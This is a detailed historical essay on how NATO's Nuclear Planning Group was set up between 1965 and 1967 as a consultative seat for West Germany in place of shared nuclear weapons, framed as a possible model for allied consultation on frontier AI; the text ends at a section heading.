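# The NATO Nuclear Planning Group: how West Germany was offered consultation instead of nuclear weapons, and whether a similar offer could work for AI

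## West Germany and nuclear weapons before 1965

The Nuclear Planning Group (NPG) is the committee in which the defence ministers of NATO, the North Atlantic alliance, discuss policy on nuclear weapons. Ministers and other officials from seven countries held its first meeting in Washington on 6 and 7 April 1967, according to NATO's *Nuclear Planning Group* (2017), an anniversary collection of documents. The United States had pressed for such a body largely with West Germany in mind. West Germany had no nuclear weapons and had promised in 1954 not to make any on its soil, but it wanted a part in the nuclear defence of Europe, and in the early 1960s it hoped to own a share of a NATO nuclear fleet. Instead, it got a permanent seat on this small committee, where it could hear about American nuclear plans and argue over them. A similar bargain is at least imaginable for frontier AI (the most capable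 general-purpose AI models at a given time), where American companies lead and some American allies could try to catch up.

How much a seat in the Nuclear Planning Group mattered to West Germany depended on what the country already had by 1965 and what it lacked.

### The promise of 1954

In 1954, the United States, Britain and France wanted West German soldiers in NATO, but they also wanted limits on what West Germany could build. At a conference in London that October, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that his government undertook "not to manufacture in its territory any atomic weapons, chemical weapons or biological weapons". Three weeks later the declaration became an annex to the *Protocol Modifying and Completing the Brussels Treaty* (1954), which the online archive GHDI reproduces. The protocol defines an atomic weapon as one that contains nuclear fuel or radioactive isotopes and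 can cause mass destruction. The definition includes any part designed mainly for such a weapon, but excludes equipment for civilian use or research. Adenauer also agreed not to build long-range missiles, large warships or strategic bombers. The protocol let the Western European Union, a defence body of seven states, lift these three bans, but not the ban on atomic weapons, by a two-thirds vote if NATO's commander asked for it.

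Washington and London planned Adenauer's promise before he made it, though officially it was his own idea. Lahti (2009), in *Security Cooperation as a Way to Stop the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, uses diplomatic files to show that the two governments had prepared a "voluntary" pledge in September, and that the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, put the idea to Adenauer the day before Adenauer offered it to the conference. Both governments thought that West Germans would resent a restriction that foreigners had openly forced on them. When a member of parliament asked what representations had led to the promise, the British foreign secretary, Anthony Eden, answered "None" and called it "a voluntary act" (Hansard, 1954).

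The promise was also narrower than it sounds. Adenauer gave up only the making of the weapons in West Germany. The promise did not cover buying or holding them, making them in another country, or doing research that stopped short of production. Some historians suspect a deliberate loophole. Lahti doubts it, because the three Western powers had asked for nothing broader since 1950. An earlier, failed treaty for a European army had already restricted atomic production in "strategically exposed areas, such as Western Germany", as a British minister explained in March 1954 (Hansard). Officials told the German public that production was restricted because Soviet troops might capture the factories. Washington also had reason not to ask for a broader promise, since it wanted to keep its own nuclear weapons in West Germany.

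In 1957 France secretly offered to develop and produce nuclear warheads jointly with West Germany. Krieger (1995) points out in *The Germans and the Nuclear Question* that the promise allowed this as long as the factory was outside West Germany. Nothing came of the offer. Adenauer later maintained that Dulles had also agreed in London that the promise held only while circumstances, above all American protection, stayed the same. A State Department study in 1962 could not find the remark in the conference record, but the note-takers had stopped at one point, and Dulles had since died. The Western European Union did little checking. As late as December 1968, a British minister told parliament that its arms control agency "does not at present engage in control activities in respect of atomic weapons" (Hansard (1968)).

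American intelligence looked for signs of a West German nuclear weapons programme and found none, as the documents in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question* show. The American embassy reported in July 1962 that there was no "deliberate intention" to start one, although some German leaders kept the possibility at the back of their minds. That September, President Kennedy told the British defence minister that if Germany began a weapons programme, the United States might have to "haul out" its forces.

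### Warheads under two keys

Meanwhile, the United States was building up a large stock of nuclear warheads in West Germany. The first American atomic weapons reached Europe in September 1954, and by 1960 there were thousands there, according to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*. In December 1957 NATO's heads of government agreed to keep stocks of warheads in Europe that allied forces, as well as American ones, could use in a war. In April 1958 the West German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauß, went to Washington to order his country's first launchers.

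This arrangement is called dual key. The ally owns the aircraft or missile, and the United States holds the warhead. Under American law, the warhead stays in American hands until the President releases it, and nobody can fit it to the ally's weapon or arm it before then. Because both governments have to act, either can prevent the weapon's use. On paper, this made West Germany a considerable nuclear power. The American ambassador told Ludwig Erhard, Adenauer's successor, that people often overlooked that Germany was "the third largest nuclear country in the world", according to a summary of their conversation in the Wilson Center Digital Archive.

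Yet Hughes (1966) writes in *The Special Committee*, a State Department intelligence report, that Bonn had "very little to say" about when and where anyone would use these weapons. A page later, Hughes writes that Germany's key already gave it a part in deciding on the use of short-range weapons. Both statements can be true, because the key let Bonn stop its own units from firing but did not let it make the President release a warhead. Bonn also had no key to the weapons that American units would fire from German territory, or to the long-range American bombers and missiles on which its defence ultimately rested. Krieger writes that West German leaders had practically no advance knowledge of when, where or on what scale a NATO nuclear strike would come.

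Even the veto over German units was somewhat uncertain. Michaels (2022), in *No Annihilation Without Representation*, describes a worry in Europe that an ally's units might fire on the orders of SACEUR, the American general commanding NATO's forces in Europe, without first asking their own government.

Other allies had sought a say over the use of American nuclear weapons, with varying success. Britain had an understanding that the President and the Prime Minister would speak personally and decide together before American nuclear weapons were used from British bases. Italy held out until the Americans extended dual key to all the nuclear weapons on its territory. Norway asked in 1960 for a right of approval over nuclear strikes on its own soil. SACEUR did not grant this, replying that commanders would seek approval "to the maximum practicable extent".

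### Security and status

Hughes gives two reasons why a European ally might want more than this: security and status.

West Germany had two conflicting worries about its security. The first was that the United States might not use nuclear weapons to defend it. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, Europeans expected that Soviet missiles would soon reach American cities, and they doubted that a President would risk the destruction of New York to save Hamburg. The Kennedy administration deepened this doubt by adopting flexible response, a strategy of meeting an attack with conventional forces where possible and turning to nuclear weapons later. The administration meant it as a fuller deterrent, but many Europeans took it as a sign that the Americans would rather not use nuclear weapons at all. If the Soviets attacked and the Americans did not use them, West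 Germany, on the front line, could expect a rapid occupation.

West Germans also feared that the Americans *would* use nuclear weapons, and that the explosions would be in Germany, because short-range weapons land near the armies. Krieger judges that a nuclear war, whichever side won, would probably have wiped out most of Germany on both sides of the Elbe.

A German veto would have eased the fear of becoming a nuclear battlefield but worsened the fear of abandonment, since Soviet planners could then have counted on hesitation in Bonn. West German officials recognised that too many fingers on the "safety catch" would make deterrence less believable, and that delay might mean nuclear strikes deep inside their own country, on an enemy who had already advanced. Michaels argues that leaving the decision with Washington therefore had advantages. A government in that position wants to influence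 the decision-maker early enough to matter, and Bonn kept asking for roughly that.

Status is harder to document as a motive because German officials rarely spoke of it. Britain had its own nuclear force and France tested its first weapon in 1960, which left West Germany as the only one of the alliance's four leading members without nuclear weapons. The French openly cited prestige as a reason for their force, and Hughes thought the British saw theirs in much the same way. He conceded that prestige and security are hard to separate as motives in any given country, since governments prefer to talk about security, and that caution applies to German statements of the period. The record does show that Bonn cared more than the other allies. Another State Department study, *European Attitudes on Independent Nuclear Capability* (Hilsman 1962), surveyed the allies and concluded that only Germany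 had clear ideas of what it wanted, and that only Germany pressed for them consistently and urgently.

### A share in the weapons

There were two broad ways to give Bonn more. Diplomats called the first a "hardware solution": West Germany would own part of some nuclear force, and perhaps control part of it. The second was consultation, which in NATO usage meant informing allies and hearing their views before a decision, without needing their agreement. (Sometimes it meant less. In several Cold War crises members learned of a decision only after someone else had taken it.)

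The hardware on offer was the Multilateral Force (MLF), a jointly owned NATO force of medium-range missiles. The American secretary of state, Christian Herter, suggested it in December 1960. Kennedy announced a version of it in December 1962 and soon settled on surface ships, with crews of mixed nationality under SACEUR's command. Any ally could join. Kennedy told the Soviet foreign minister that the force was partly meant to make it harder for West Germany to demand its own nuclear arsenal. The United States would have kept a veto over firing, and most of the argument was about that veto. West Germany would have gained a real part in deciding how to use some long-range weapons, but no assurance that the Americans would agree to fire them, which had been the original worry. Removing the veto would have given the allies the power to start a nuclear war. The Soviet ambassador in Washington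 predicted that West Germany would try to remove it by replacing unanimity with majority voting, and a colleague of his said that the force would expose Germans to "the nuclear disease".

The plan had little support by 1964. France opposed it as a device for American leadership, and Britain disliked the prospect of German access to nuclear weapons in peacetime. Eight countries had been working on the details in Paris since October 1963 without settling them, and Erhard made agreement harder in autumn 1964 by suggesting that Bonn and Washington might go ahead alone. In December President Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies, and let the instruction leak to a newspaper. The British then proposed a rival plan, the Atlantic Nuclear Force, built around their own bombers and submarines. According to Alberque, Johnson concluded that whatever suited Bonn would be unacceptable to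 London, and vice versa. The German government nevertheless kept asking for nuclear hardware.

### The Athens Guidelines

For most of the 1950s NATO assumed that the Americans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and Dulles told the allies in 1954 that he would consult them except where there was no time. By 1961 nobody was sure how the decision would be made. Some thought that American commanders already had authority to fire if attacked. West Germany's top soldier, General Adolf Heusinger, believed that SACEUR needed the unanimous consent of the North Atlantic Council, where all fifteen members sat. That October, *The Question of the Political Authorities* (1961), a note from NATO's secretary general to the members' ambassadors, recorded general agreement that the matter needed clarifying and mentioned that the Germans had already submitted their views on control.

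Early in 1962 the secretary general, Dirk Stikker, proposed weighted voting, or else a small group of states that would decide for the rest. The United States accepted neither. It would, however, accept guidelines on how the President used his authority, as an American official told Stikker in the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Ministers approved a set of them at Athens in May 1962. The Athens Guidelines distinguish three cases:

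- **Nuclear attack.** If the Soviet Union attacked NATO with nuclear weapons, the allies accepted that the chance to consult would be "extremely limited".
- **Large conventional attack.** Here the allies "anticipated" consultation, which is an expectation and not a commitment.
- **Lesser aggression.** If a smaller or more ambiguous attack still threatened the forces and territory in its path, and conventional forces could not hold it, then the decision to use nuclear weapons "would be subject to prior consultation" in the Council.

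The promise to consult was firmer for smaller, slower wars. This was better for Bonn than it may appear, because by the early 1960s NATO planners thought a limited clash, such as a seizure of West Berlin, was more likely than a full invasion. Washington also agreed that year to consult the Council about using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, if time permitted.

The Athens guidelines provided for prior consultation, but they did not require the allies' consent and set out no procedure. A Pentagon paper written two months after the Athens meeting said that nobody had officially defined how the Council would reach a decision, and it described SACEUR as receiving his authority from "unspecified NATO authorities". An American Senate report of 1985 concluded from the guidelines' phrase "time and circumstances permitting" that consultation was not mandatory.

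Public accounts of the guidelines were more favourable than the text itself. The communiqué, NATO (1962), left out the three cases and announced that the United States would keep supplying the nuclear weapons NATO needed and that members would exchange information about them. The British defence minister gave parliament a generous reading of the guidelines, saying that non-nuclear allies could now play "a full part in the formulation of N.A.T.O. defence policy" (Hansard (1962)).

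The Athens guidelines of 1962 did nothing for West Germany's status. It would speak in the Council as one of fifteen members, on the same footing as Luxembourg, while the British Prime Minister kept his direct access to the American President. Nor did anyone present the guidelines as a replacement for nuclear hardware. The Press' *Nuclear Arms* (1962), a newspaper report published a few weeks before the meeting, said they would be no substitute for the proposed NATO missile force. Four years later, Hughes listed Athens among several steps that had failed to produce either meaningful consultation or a "select" role for West Germany, which he called the nub of the alliance's nuclear problem. The Multilateral Force had stalled and the problem remained unsolved in May 1965, when the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, proposed a small committee of ministers to discuss nuclear planning.

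## 1965–1967: from McNamara's proposal to the first meeting of the Nuclear Planning Group

### A committee of four or five

At a meeting of NATO's defence ministers in Paris on 31 May 1965, McNamara suggested that four or five of them form a "Select Committee" to study how the allies could take a larger part in planning the use of nuclear weapons, including America's own long-range missiles and bombers. The committee could also look for better communications, so that governments could consult each other in a crisis. Washington had not described the idea to the other governments in advance, according to Hughes's intelligence report of 22 September 1966, which is the fullest account of the sixteen months after the meeting.

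People interpreted McNamara's proposal differently. A reporter for Time understood it as a "hotline" network to replace slow diplomatic channels, and supposed that the members would be the United States, Britain, West Germany and, if President de Gaulle agreed, France. Italy was not on that list, but officials in Rome quickly showed interest. The Italian government's *Draft Telegram to Italian Embassies and Permanent Representative to NATO* (1965), dated the day McNamara spoke, welcomes the committee as part of a necessary widening of nuclear responsibilities, which were then concentrated in Washington. At the same meeting, McNamara denied a rumour from Germany that the Americans were thinking of withdrawing their nuclear weapons from Europe. He said that within a year there would be twice as many warheads there as in 1961.

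NATO had already taken small steps towards wider participation. After a meeting in Ottawa in May 1963, SACEUR opened his nuclear planning staff, until then all American and British, to officers from other allies. Allied officers also joined his liaison team at Omaha, the headquarters of the American strategic bombers, and a Belgian general became his deputy for nuclear affairs. Hughes thought these steps, like the Athens guidelines, had not gone far enough.

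Talks on the Multilateral Force and Britain's rival plan were still open, and American officials insisted that the committee would be in addition to them. But the U.S. Department of State's *Introduction* to its documents on the period later described the committee as McNamara's response to the failure of both plans. Erhard told McNamara on 8 June that he favoured the idea, but German officials told the American embassy in Bonn that they worried others would see the committee as a substitute for a jointly owned force.

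### Ten countries instead of five

The French had promised in May to study the proposal. On 7 July they told the North Atlantic Council that they saw "no usefulness" in it and would not take part. Hughes presumes they viewed it as another American attempt to extend influence in Europe.

NATO's secretary general, Manlio Brosio, thought in October that the French might just possibly attend if nobody discussed the Multilateral Force or the British plan. McNamara had no objection to their coming, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Circular Airgram From the Department of State to the Posts* (1965), but he would not restrict the agenda to bring them in. This suited Bonn, since it left ministers free to talk about hardware. On the same visit to Washington Brosio asked whether the Americans had quietly dropped the joint force. They assured him that the force and the committee were "independently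 valid and parallel". They also agreed with him that West Germany, without more of a voice in nuclear affairs, would in time be driven towards a nuclear force of its own. (Hughes, a year later, thought this quite unlikely.)

Most of the other allies wanted to join. By the autumn the committee had ten members: the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Greece and Turkey. France, Iceland, Luxembourg, Norway and Portugal stayed out. The "Select" Committee became the Special Committee.

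Ten ministers were too many for a frank talk about nuclear secrets, so the Americans wanted three working groups under the main committee. One of them, the Nuclear Planning Working Group, would be the small committee that McNamara had originally proposed. The other two would work out what information governments would need for consultation in a crisis and how it would reach them. Brosio would chair the full committee, which could make recommendations to the Council but had no power to decide anything. It was to be temporary, but it had no end date.

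### Turkey wins the draw

The ten ministers met in Paris on 27 November 1965. American diplomats had settled nearly everything beforehand, including the four members of each working group. The planning group was to consist of the United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy.

The Dutch defence minister, Piet de Jong, arrived with orders from his cabinet to insist on a place for a smaller country, meaning the Netherlands, although his ambassador to NATO had advised against making an issue of it. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* describes the dispute that followed. Denis Healey, the British defence minister, joked that a group of four "would lack its fifth wheel". The Canadians, Turks and Belgians did not see why the Dutch should represent them. Discussion over lunch and telephone calls to The Hague changed nobody's mind,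 so the ministers withdrew to a private room and drew lots for the fifth place, which Turkey won. Each of the three groups ended up with five members.

| Working group | Chair | Members besides the United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|
| I: Intelligence and data | Britain | Belgium, Canada, Greece |
| II: Communications | Netherlands | Canada, Denmark, Netherlands |
| III: Nuclear planning | United States | West Germany, Italy, Turkey |

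Canada had also wanted a planning seat, and got places in both of the other groups as consolation. West Germany did not have to enter the draw for a planning seat.

McNamara then told the ministers how many American warheads were in Europe, broken down by type, host country and the nationality of the forces that would deliver them. He did not give the yields of these weapons, but he gave both total numbers and yields for the American strategic forces. The ministers could share the figures with those at home who needed to know. The American mission told the U.S. Department of State that it had heard no scepticism about American intentions during or around the meeting. The mission had organised the meeting, so it may not have been impartial. Still, the figures gave the ministers' governments information they needed to debate the stockpile.

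Healey concluded from them that NATO had "all the hardware we need for any conceivable purpose" and plenty of military machinery for releasing the weapons, but no political way of deciding to use them. Without that, he argued, the rest was irrelevant. This was bad news for Bonn, because he thought it "futile" to discuss collective ownership until the allies knew how they would use what they already had.

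The West German defence minister, Kai-Uwe von Hassel, disagreed. He said that no country could depend entirely on the decisions of others for its security, and that the committee could not replace a collective nuclear force. "Technical improvements" alone would not be enough. German officials repeated this to the Americans in private after the meeting. The Germans feared that the committee would distract attention from the Multilateral Force, and they disliked seeing Britain on all three working groups.

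The Greek minister thought that countries where the weapons were stationed should have a responsibility to match the nuclear powers' veto. Turkey proposed giving NATO's commanders advance authority to use tactical weapons, those meant for use on or near the battlefield, so that in an emergency they would not have to wait for political consultation. The American mission called this "curious" and did not expect it to come up again. Paul Hellyer of Canada asked whether the Council would have to be unanimous in an emergency, and whether one country could stop a NATO commander from using the weapons or delay him by failing to decide. Nobody answered him directly, but most of those present seemed to assume that each government would decide in its own capital and use the Council to exchange views.

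All this was still unsettled in December. The French foreign minister, Maurice Couve de Murville, tried to get NATO to wind up the committee by the following spring, but gave way within days. In the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Mission to the North Atlantic Treaty Organization* for that week, the American mission attributed his retreat partly to the French presidential election, then days away, and partly to a growing feeling among the allies that they could manage without France. The same month, Erhard took a paper to Washington that again asked for a hardware solution. President Johnson agreed that the Americans, British and Germans should start considering it early in 1966.

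### What the Americans wanted

Two days before the planning group's first meeting, officials from the State Department, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff met to work out their aims. The State Department's U. Alexis Johnson circulated the minutes afterwards in *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs*. According to the minutes, John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, explained that when McNamara talked of involving "the Europeans" he meant the Germans, and von Hassel in particular. McNamara would have preferred to discuss these matters with the British and Germans alone, but the Italians objected strongly to meetings of three, and the State Department did not want to offend them.

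McNaughton also said that McNamara saw the committee as a possible alternative to hardware. American diplomats were telling Bonn something different, and the officials at the meeting agreed instead to make the committee as meaningful as possible "without prejudice to the hardware solution". The British were pressing to make it a substitute for hardware, and Johnson thought their pressure counterproductive. The Germans had already written that they did not want the committee to compete with hardware.

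McNaughton conceded that, to some extent, McNamara wanted the allies to reach the conclusions the Americans had already reached, for example that NATO needed no more medium-range missiles. If von Hassel came to agree, the military case for the Multilateral Force would be gone. But McNamara knew he could push the allies too hard, and his officials warned him against hurrying. General Andrew Goodpaster, who represented the Joint Chiefs, thought that having a real discussion mattered more than the choice of subject, and that it would be healthy for the allies to learn that the Americans did not know all the answers.

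The officials did not know how much of a say the allies would get, and Johnson thought that only the highest levels of government could answer that question. He felt sure that in a crisis the President would want to choose whom he consulted, about what and under what conditions, and would not relish "14 colored phones ringing in his office". The meeting considered hot lines between governments, joint studies of particular weapons and allied representatives at the Strategic Air Command in Omaha. The Joint Chiefs wanted to look very carefully at the idea of representatives in Omaha. Johnson told his colleagues to aim for as much allied participation as possible, but to bring back for review any proposal that would disclose sensitive information or commit the United States to a significantly larger allied role.

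### Washington, February 1966

The five ministers of the planning group met in Washington on 17 and 18 February 1966, with McNamara in the chair, to discuss strategic weapons. West Germany had sent a memorandum beforehand. *Botschafter Grewe, Paris (NATO), an das Auswärtige Amt* (Grewe, 1966), a telegram from Bonn's ambassador to NATO, includes parts of it in the editors' notes. West Germany wrote that, from a European point of view, the American strategic weapons were "external forces" because the alliance depended on them for protection but had no influence over their use. It considered the Athens guidelines a valuable advance, but thought consultation was too limited if it began only when the Soviets were attacking or about to attack. Bonn wanted to be involved earlier, through continuous participation in the planning.

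The Germans also had complaints about how the existing arrangements worked. Officers from non-nuclear allies served on NATO's planning staffs for a few years at a time and had no formal authority to present their governments' views or keep them informed. The arrangements for assessing Soviet forces were worse. Only the Standing Group, a small military body on which West Germany had no seat, evaluated the intelligence, so most allies had no part in judging how large the threat was.

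McNamara opened the meeting with questions instead of briefings. According to Hughes, the non-nuclear ministers asked for three assurances:

- that an attack on them would bring a nuclear response in time;
- that nobody would start nuclear strikes too early, especially from their territory;
- that the allies would share the risk of nuclear devastation as equally as possible.

The first two were in tension, and both were old German worries. The Americans then explained how they judged the Soviet threat and how they planned, bought, deployed and targeted their strategic weapons. They did not hand out the briefing papers. The officials planned to have allied experts study the material in Washington.

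According to Hughes, the exchanges were frank and lively, and McNamara said he had learned more about his colleagues' views in three hours than in the previous five years. One exchange shows why Bonn did not want to leave the discussion to others. Healey proposed calling a weapon "strategic" if its use would probably provoke the Soviet Union into a general attack, at least on Western Europe. McNamara supported him with a similar test, whether using the weapon would probably lead to the destruction of one's own country or an ally's. Von Hassel replied, according to his own report home, that by Healey's definition the weapons everyone called tactical were practically always strategic for Germany. The Germans also pointed out that the Americans had explained in detail what would happen once the President released the weapons. The Germans were at least as interested in how he would make that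 decision and what might influence him.

The ministers agreed that the existing nuclear forces were generally large enough, and that the non-nuclear allies' part in planning needed more thought. They asked for a paper on changes in organisation and procedure that would let these allies take part "across the whole spectrum of nuclear weapons", and arranged to meet again in April to discuss tactical weapons. Von Hassel repeated that the committee would not by itself satisfy German interests, but this time he did not specifically press for a collective force.

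### London, April 1966

On 7 March 1966 de Gaulle told President Johnson that France was taking its forces out of NATO's integrated command, and that foreign troops and bases in France must come under French command. NATO had to find a new headquarters and rearrange much of its defence, but the planning group continued its work.

Wilhelm Grewe, the West German ambassador, was meanwhile preparing a paper for its second meeting. His draft of 1 April is the most detailed list of what Bonn wanted at this stage, though von Hassel still had to see a final version. It begins by distinguishing strategic from tactical weapons. Grewe argued that strategic weapons would be considered in a few extreme situations, in which the facts would more or less determine the decision. Tactical weapons might be considered in many situations, including quite small attacks, and the decision to use them was more political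 because somebody would have to weigh the risks and use judgement. He argued that some non-nuclear allies had a special claim to take part in that decision, because they trained and paid for forces that would fire the weapons, had handed command of those forces to SACEUR, and would have the weapons fired from their own soil.

The list of subjects is long. Grewe wanted a say in:

- the assessment of the threat to Europe, especially from Soviet medium-range missiles and aircraft;
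- the principles for choosing targets and ranking them;
- the rules for strikes on allied or neutral territory, such as limits on explosive power and measures to protect civilians;
- the rules for using a few weapons selectively, including a demonstration shot at no target;
- the stocking and control of warhead depots on German soil;
- the decision to switch nuclear strike aircraft to conventional bombing.

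He did not ask for ownership of any weapons or for a say in individual targets, which he thought would be militarily unwise and would damage NATO's integrated command. His not asking for ownership is limited evidence of his views on it, because the London meeting was about tactical weapons and the Multilateral Force was about strategic ones.

Grewe's account shows that West Germany knew startlingly little about plans for nuclear strikes, given how many warheads were on its territory. The non-nuclear allies knew SACEUR's general emergency plan in full, but they had only a vague idea of his nuclear strike plan, picked up from oral briefings and from their officers on his staff. NATO had two procedures for releasing nuclear weapons, one for general war and one, selective release, for everything short of it. Both required a prior decision by the "political authorities", but Grewe could say for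 certain only that the American President, or for British weapons the Prime Minister, had to agree. It was unclear whether SACEUR then had to ask anyone else, and Grewe wanted the group to find out. NATO had tried to clear up much the same question in 1961, and Hellyer had put it to the ministers in November.

Grewe also denied that the American weapons in West Germany were under dual key, either in law or in fact. Germans manned some of the launchers, but from an early stage of alert those soldiers came under SACEUR's operational command, and Bonn had no direct communications with them. German guards at the warhead depots had no influence on the use of the warheads. This contradicts Hughes, who counted the German launchers as giving Bonn a part in the decision. Grewe was arguing for more German influence, so he had reason to play down what Germany had. But his point about communications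 is concrete, and it supports the European fear that an ally's units might fire on SACEUR's orders alone, since Bonn could hardly veto a launch if it could not reach the soldiers at the launchers.

Grewe noted that more and more Germans were calling for a veto over nuclear weapons fired from or at their country. He did not endorse the demand, but he wrote that no government could be indifferent to such risks and leave the responsibility to others.

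The ministers met in London on 28 and 29 April. SACEUR and his counterpart for the Atlantic, also an American, described in detail the tactical nuclear weapons available to them. The British presented the lessons of war games they had held in Germany in 1963 and 1965. Hughes again reports strong interest and spirited argument. The ministers agreed that NATO seemed to have enough tactical weapons, but seriously doubted how useful they were. They found it hard to predict whether NATO would gain on balance by using them first in anything less than general war, given the fallout on allied territory and the danger of escalation.

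This written record was important to West Germany. The Athens guidelines had promised consultation most firmly for limited attacks, and these were now the attacks for which the ministers doubted that a nuclear reply would help. The minute bound nobody, but a German minister who feared that Germany would become a nuclear battlefield could now quote an agreed text that the Americans had accepted.

Hughes writes that von Hassel "seemed relaxed" about hardware in London, where he did not reserve the German position as he had at earlier meetings. This is an American reading of his mood, and he might have kept quiet for tactical reasons, since France was leaving the command. Still, his statements over those months suggest that he was pressing less for a collective force. In November he had said flatly that the committee could not replace one. In February he called the committee insufficient without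 dwelling on the alternative. By April he said nothing about it, though his government had not changed its official policy.

The London meeting also raised the idea of a permanent body to replace the Special Committee.

### Paris, July 1966: hardware on the record

By the summer the other two working groups had made progress. The data group found that governments could already get most of the information they would need in a crisis from somewhere in NATO, but that the alliance handled it badly. The communications group concluded that timely consultation would need additional networks.

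The full Special Committee met in Paris on 26 July. Hughes explains that the meeting was mainly meant to give the ministers outside the planning group a sense of taking part. Those ministers received many of the papers that the group's five members had seen. Norway and Portugal had now joined the committee, bringing it to twelve members.

The planning group met briefly the same afternoon. The Americans had circulated an outline of a permanent organisation and wanted it approved at the meeting. Britain and West Germany held back. During the crisis with France, they did not want to provoke Paris further, or to annoy the smaller allies, by setting up a permanent inner circle in which a few countries would have all the interesting discussions. The ministers postponed the matter until September.

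They did argue about what the new body should be allowed to discuss. The Americans had drafted a minute that included joint or collective nuclear sharing in the body's mandate, and Healey asked them to take it out. He said some members of the British government believed that creating a permanent planning group should end talk of collective nuclear hardware for good. Britain was keen on a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and many allies thought that any plan giving West Germany partial control of such weapons would ruin the chance of Soviet agreement.

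Von Hassel accepted the deletion on the condition that the record of the meeting show that the ministers did not exclude hardware from the subjects the permanent group could discuss. Bonn therefore kept its right to raise the matter, but the new body no longer had any instruction to work on it. If West Germany wanted to discuss hardware, it would have to reopen a subject that Britain wanted closed and few other allies would welcome. Von Hassel's willingness to accept these terms suggests that hardware was no longer his main aim.

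### Rome and the two committees

The members' ambassadors worked on the American outline through August and September and largely agreed on two bodies. The Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee (NDAC) would be open to the defence minister of any interested member, and the secretary general would chair it. Under it, a Nuclear Planning Group of five or six ministers would continue the working group's close discussions. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Italy would have permanent seats, and one or two other countries would take turns.

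The arrangement dealt with two complaints. Any ally could join the larger committee, so none could say that NATO had shut it out. West Germany would have a seat in the smaller one, where the Americans would explain nuclear matters. The Standing Group had just been abolished, so the planning group would be NATO's only formal inner circle, and Hughes thought that membership might well satisfy West Germany's remaining desire for status.

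They had not settled who would chair the smaller group. McNamara had chaired the working group from the start. Brosio, who chaired the Special Committee, thought he should chair the planning group too, to coordinate nuclear planning with the rest of NATO's planning. All five members of the working group opposed this, but they were willing to let him or a representative attend.

Hughes finished his report on 22 September, the day before the Rome meeting, and warned that some ministers might well prefer to delay again. But after a single day's discussion, the five ministers recommended permanent arrangements for nuclear planning to the Special Committee. Unlike the sessions in Washington and London, the Rome meeting dealt with organisation and procedure, and the communiqué in NATO's anniversary collection mentions no new disclosures about weapons.

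NATO's defence ministers approved the plan in Paris on 14 December 1966, without France. In the communiqué, they described it as a further step in the process begun at Athens. They also approved new arrangements for exchanging information in a crisis and, in principle, a communications system for the whole alliance, but asked only for more study of consultation procedures. They announced that the Special Committee had completed its task, and they did not mention joint ownership of nuclear weapons.

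Five days later the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee held its first meeting and filled the planning group, which had grown to seven seats. It chose Canada, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Britain and the United States for January 1967 to June 1968, with Greece to take over Turkey's seat partway through. The Dutch and the Canadians got the seats they had failed to get the year before.

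NATO's press release listed the seven countries without distinguishing permanent members from the others. But according to NATO's web page *Nuclear Planning Group (NPG)* (2026), the United States, Britain, Italy and West Germany had permanent seats, while other eligible allies rotated through the remaining three. Rotating terms were nominally a year, although the first ran for eighteen months. This was a clear gain for West Germany over Athens, where it had been one of fifteen members. It now sat permanently with the United States and Britain, while allies such as Belgium and Denmark took turns.

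Brosio won the argument over who should chair the group. NATO named him chairman when it announced the first meeting in March 1967, although all five ministers had wanted otherwise in September. The published documents do not explain why they changed their minds. Having him as chairman was of some use to the smaller allies because the secretary general, unlike an American defense secretary, answered to the whole alliance.

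The planning group did the detailed work for the Nuclear Defence Affairs Committee, which reviewed and formally approved its proposals, normally once a year, and advised the North Atlantic Council. The ministers could recommend principles and ask for studies, but neither they nor the chairman could take a nuclear decision in the alliance's name. They could not release a warhead or stop the President from releasing one, and membership gave no country a share in any weapon. The allies had still not agreed on answers to Hellyer's questions about vetoes and delay in an emergency.

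### The first meeting, April 1967

Erhard's government fell late in 1966, and by the time the Nuclear Planning Group met in Washington in April 1967, Gerhard Schröder had replaced von Hassel as West Germany's defence minister. Schröder (not the later chancellor) had been Erhard's foreign minister and had publicly supported hardware. The Netherlands also had a new defence minister, Willem den Toom. Healey, Hellyer and Topaloglu of Turkey had also attended the November 1965 meeting, when the ministers drew lots.

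According to NATO's communiqué, a different minister led the discussion of each main subject. McNamara led the one on strategic forces and reviewed how the Soviet threat had changed since February 1966. The ministers concluded that the existing forces and the plans for using them were adequate, as McNamara had hoped. They had said much the same about the size of the forces at the working group's first meeting.

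McNamara then turned to defences against ballistic missiles, a subject his officials had hesitated to raise with the Germans a year earlier. McNaughton had feared that the Germans would simply decide missile defence was a good thing for Germany, and had wondered what the Americans would do then. The ministers discussed the technology, strategy, cost and existing Soviet defences, and agreed to keep the subject under review. McNamara also reported on his government's talks with Moscow about slowing the arms race. The communiqué records that the United States intended to keep its allies "fully advised", a promise to inform them that did not mention asking for their views first.

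Healey led the discussion of tactical weapons. The ministers considered their number sufficient but wanted to keep the mix of types under review, and they ordered several studies on how NATO might use them. The studies took the group beyond listening to American briefings by having the allies' own officials work on questions that the London meeting had left open.

Topaloglu led a discussion of atomic demolition munitions, nuclear charges that soldiers would place in the ground to block an enemy's advance. Turkey, which had gained its original seat by a draw, had been thinking about the release of such weapons for some time. It had followed its proposal of November 1965 with a paper for the first working group meeting, and Grewe had pointed to the ideas in that paper when he suggested special release procedures for purely defensive weapons. The American mission had wrongly expected to hear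 no more from the Turks on the subject. The ministers agreed to study it further.

Schröder spoke on host countries, the allies on or from whose territory NATO would use the weapons. This was the subject of most concern to West Germany, and close to what Grewe had set out a year before. The other ministers gave host countries no new rights. They noted that governments could already exert "a direct influence" on nuclear planning through the new group and NATO's Military Committee, promised detailed studies, and put the matter on the agenda for their next meeting, in Ankara that September.

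On the second day President Johnson received the ministers at the White House for less than half an hour. They posed in the flower garden for a group photograph that included the defence minister of West Germany, which had wanted a visible role in nuclear affairs.

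## 1967–1975: what West Germany's voice was worth under the rules

### Planning and deciding

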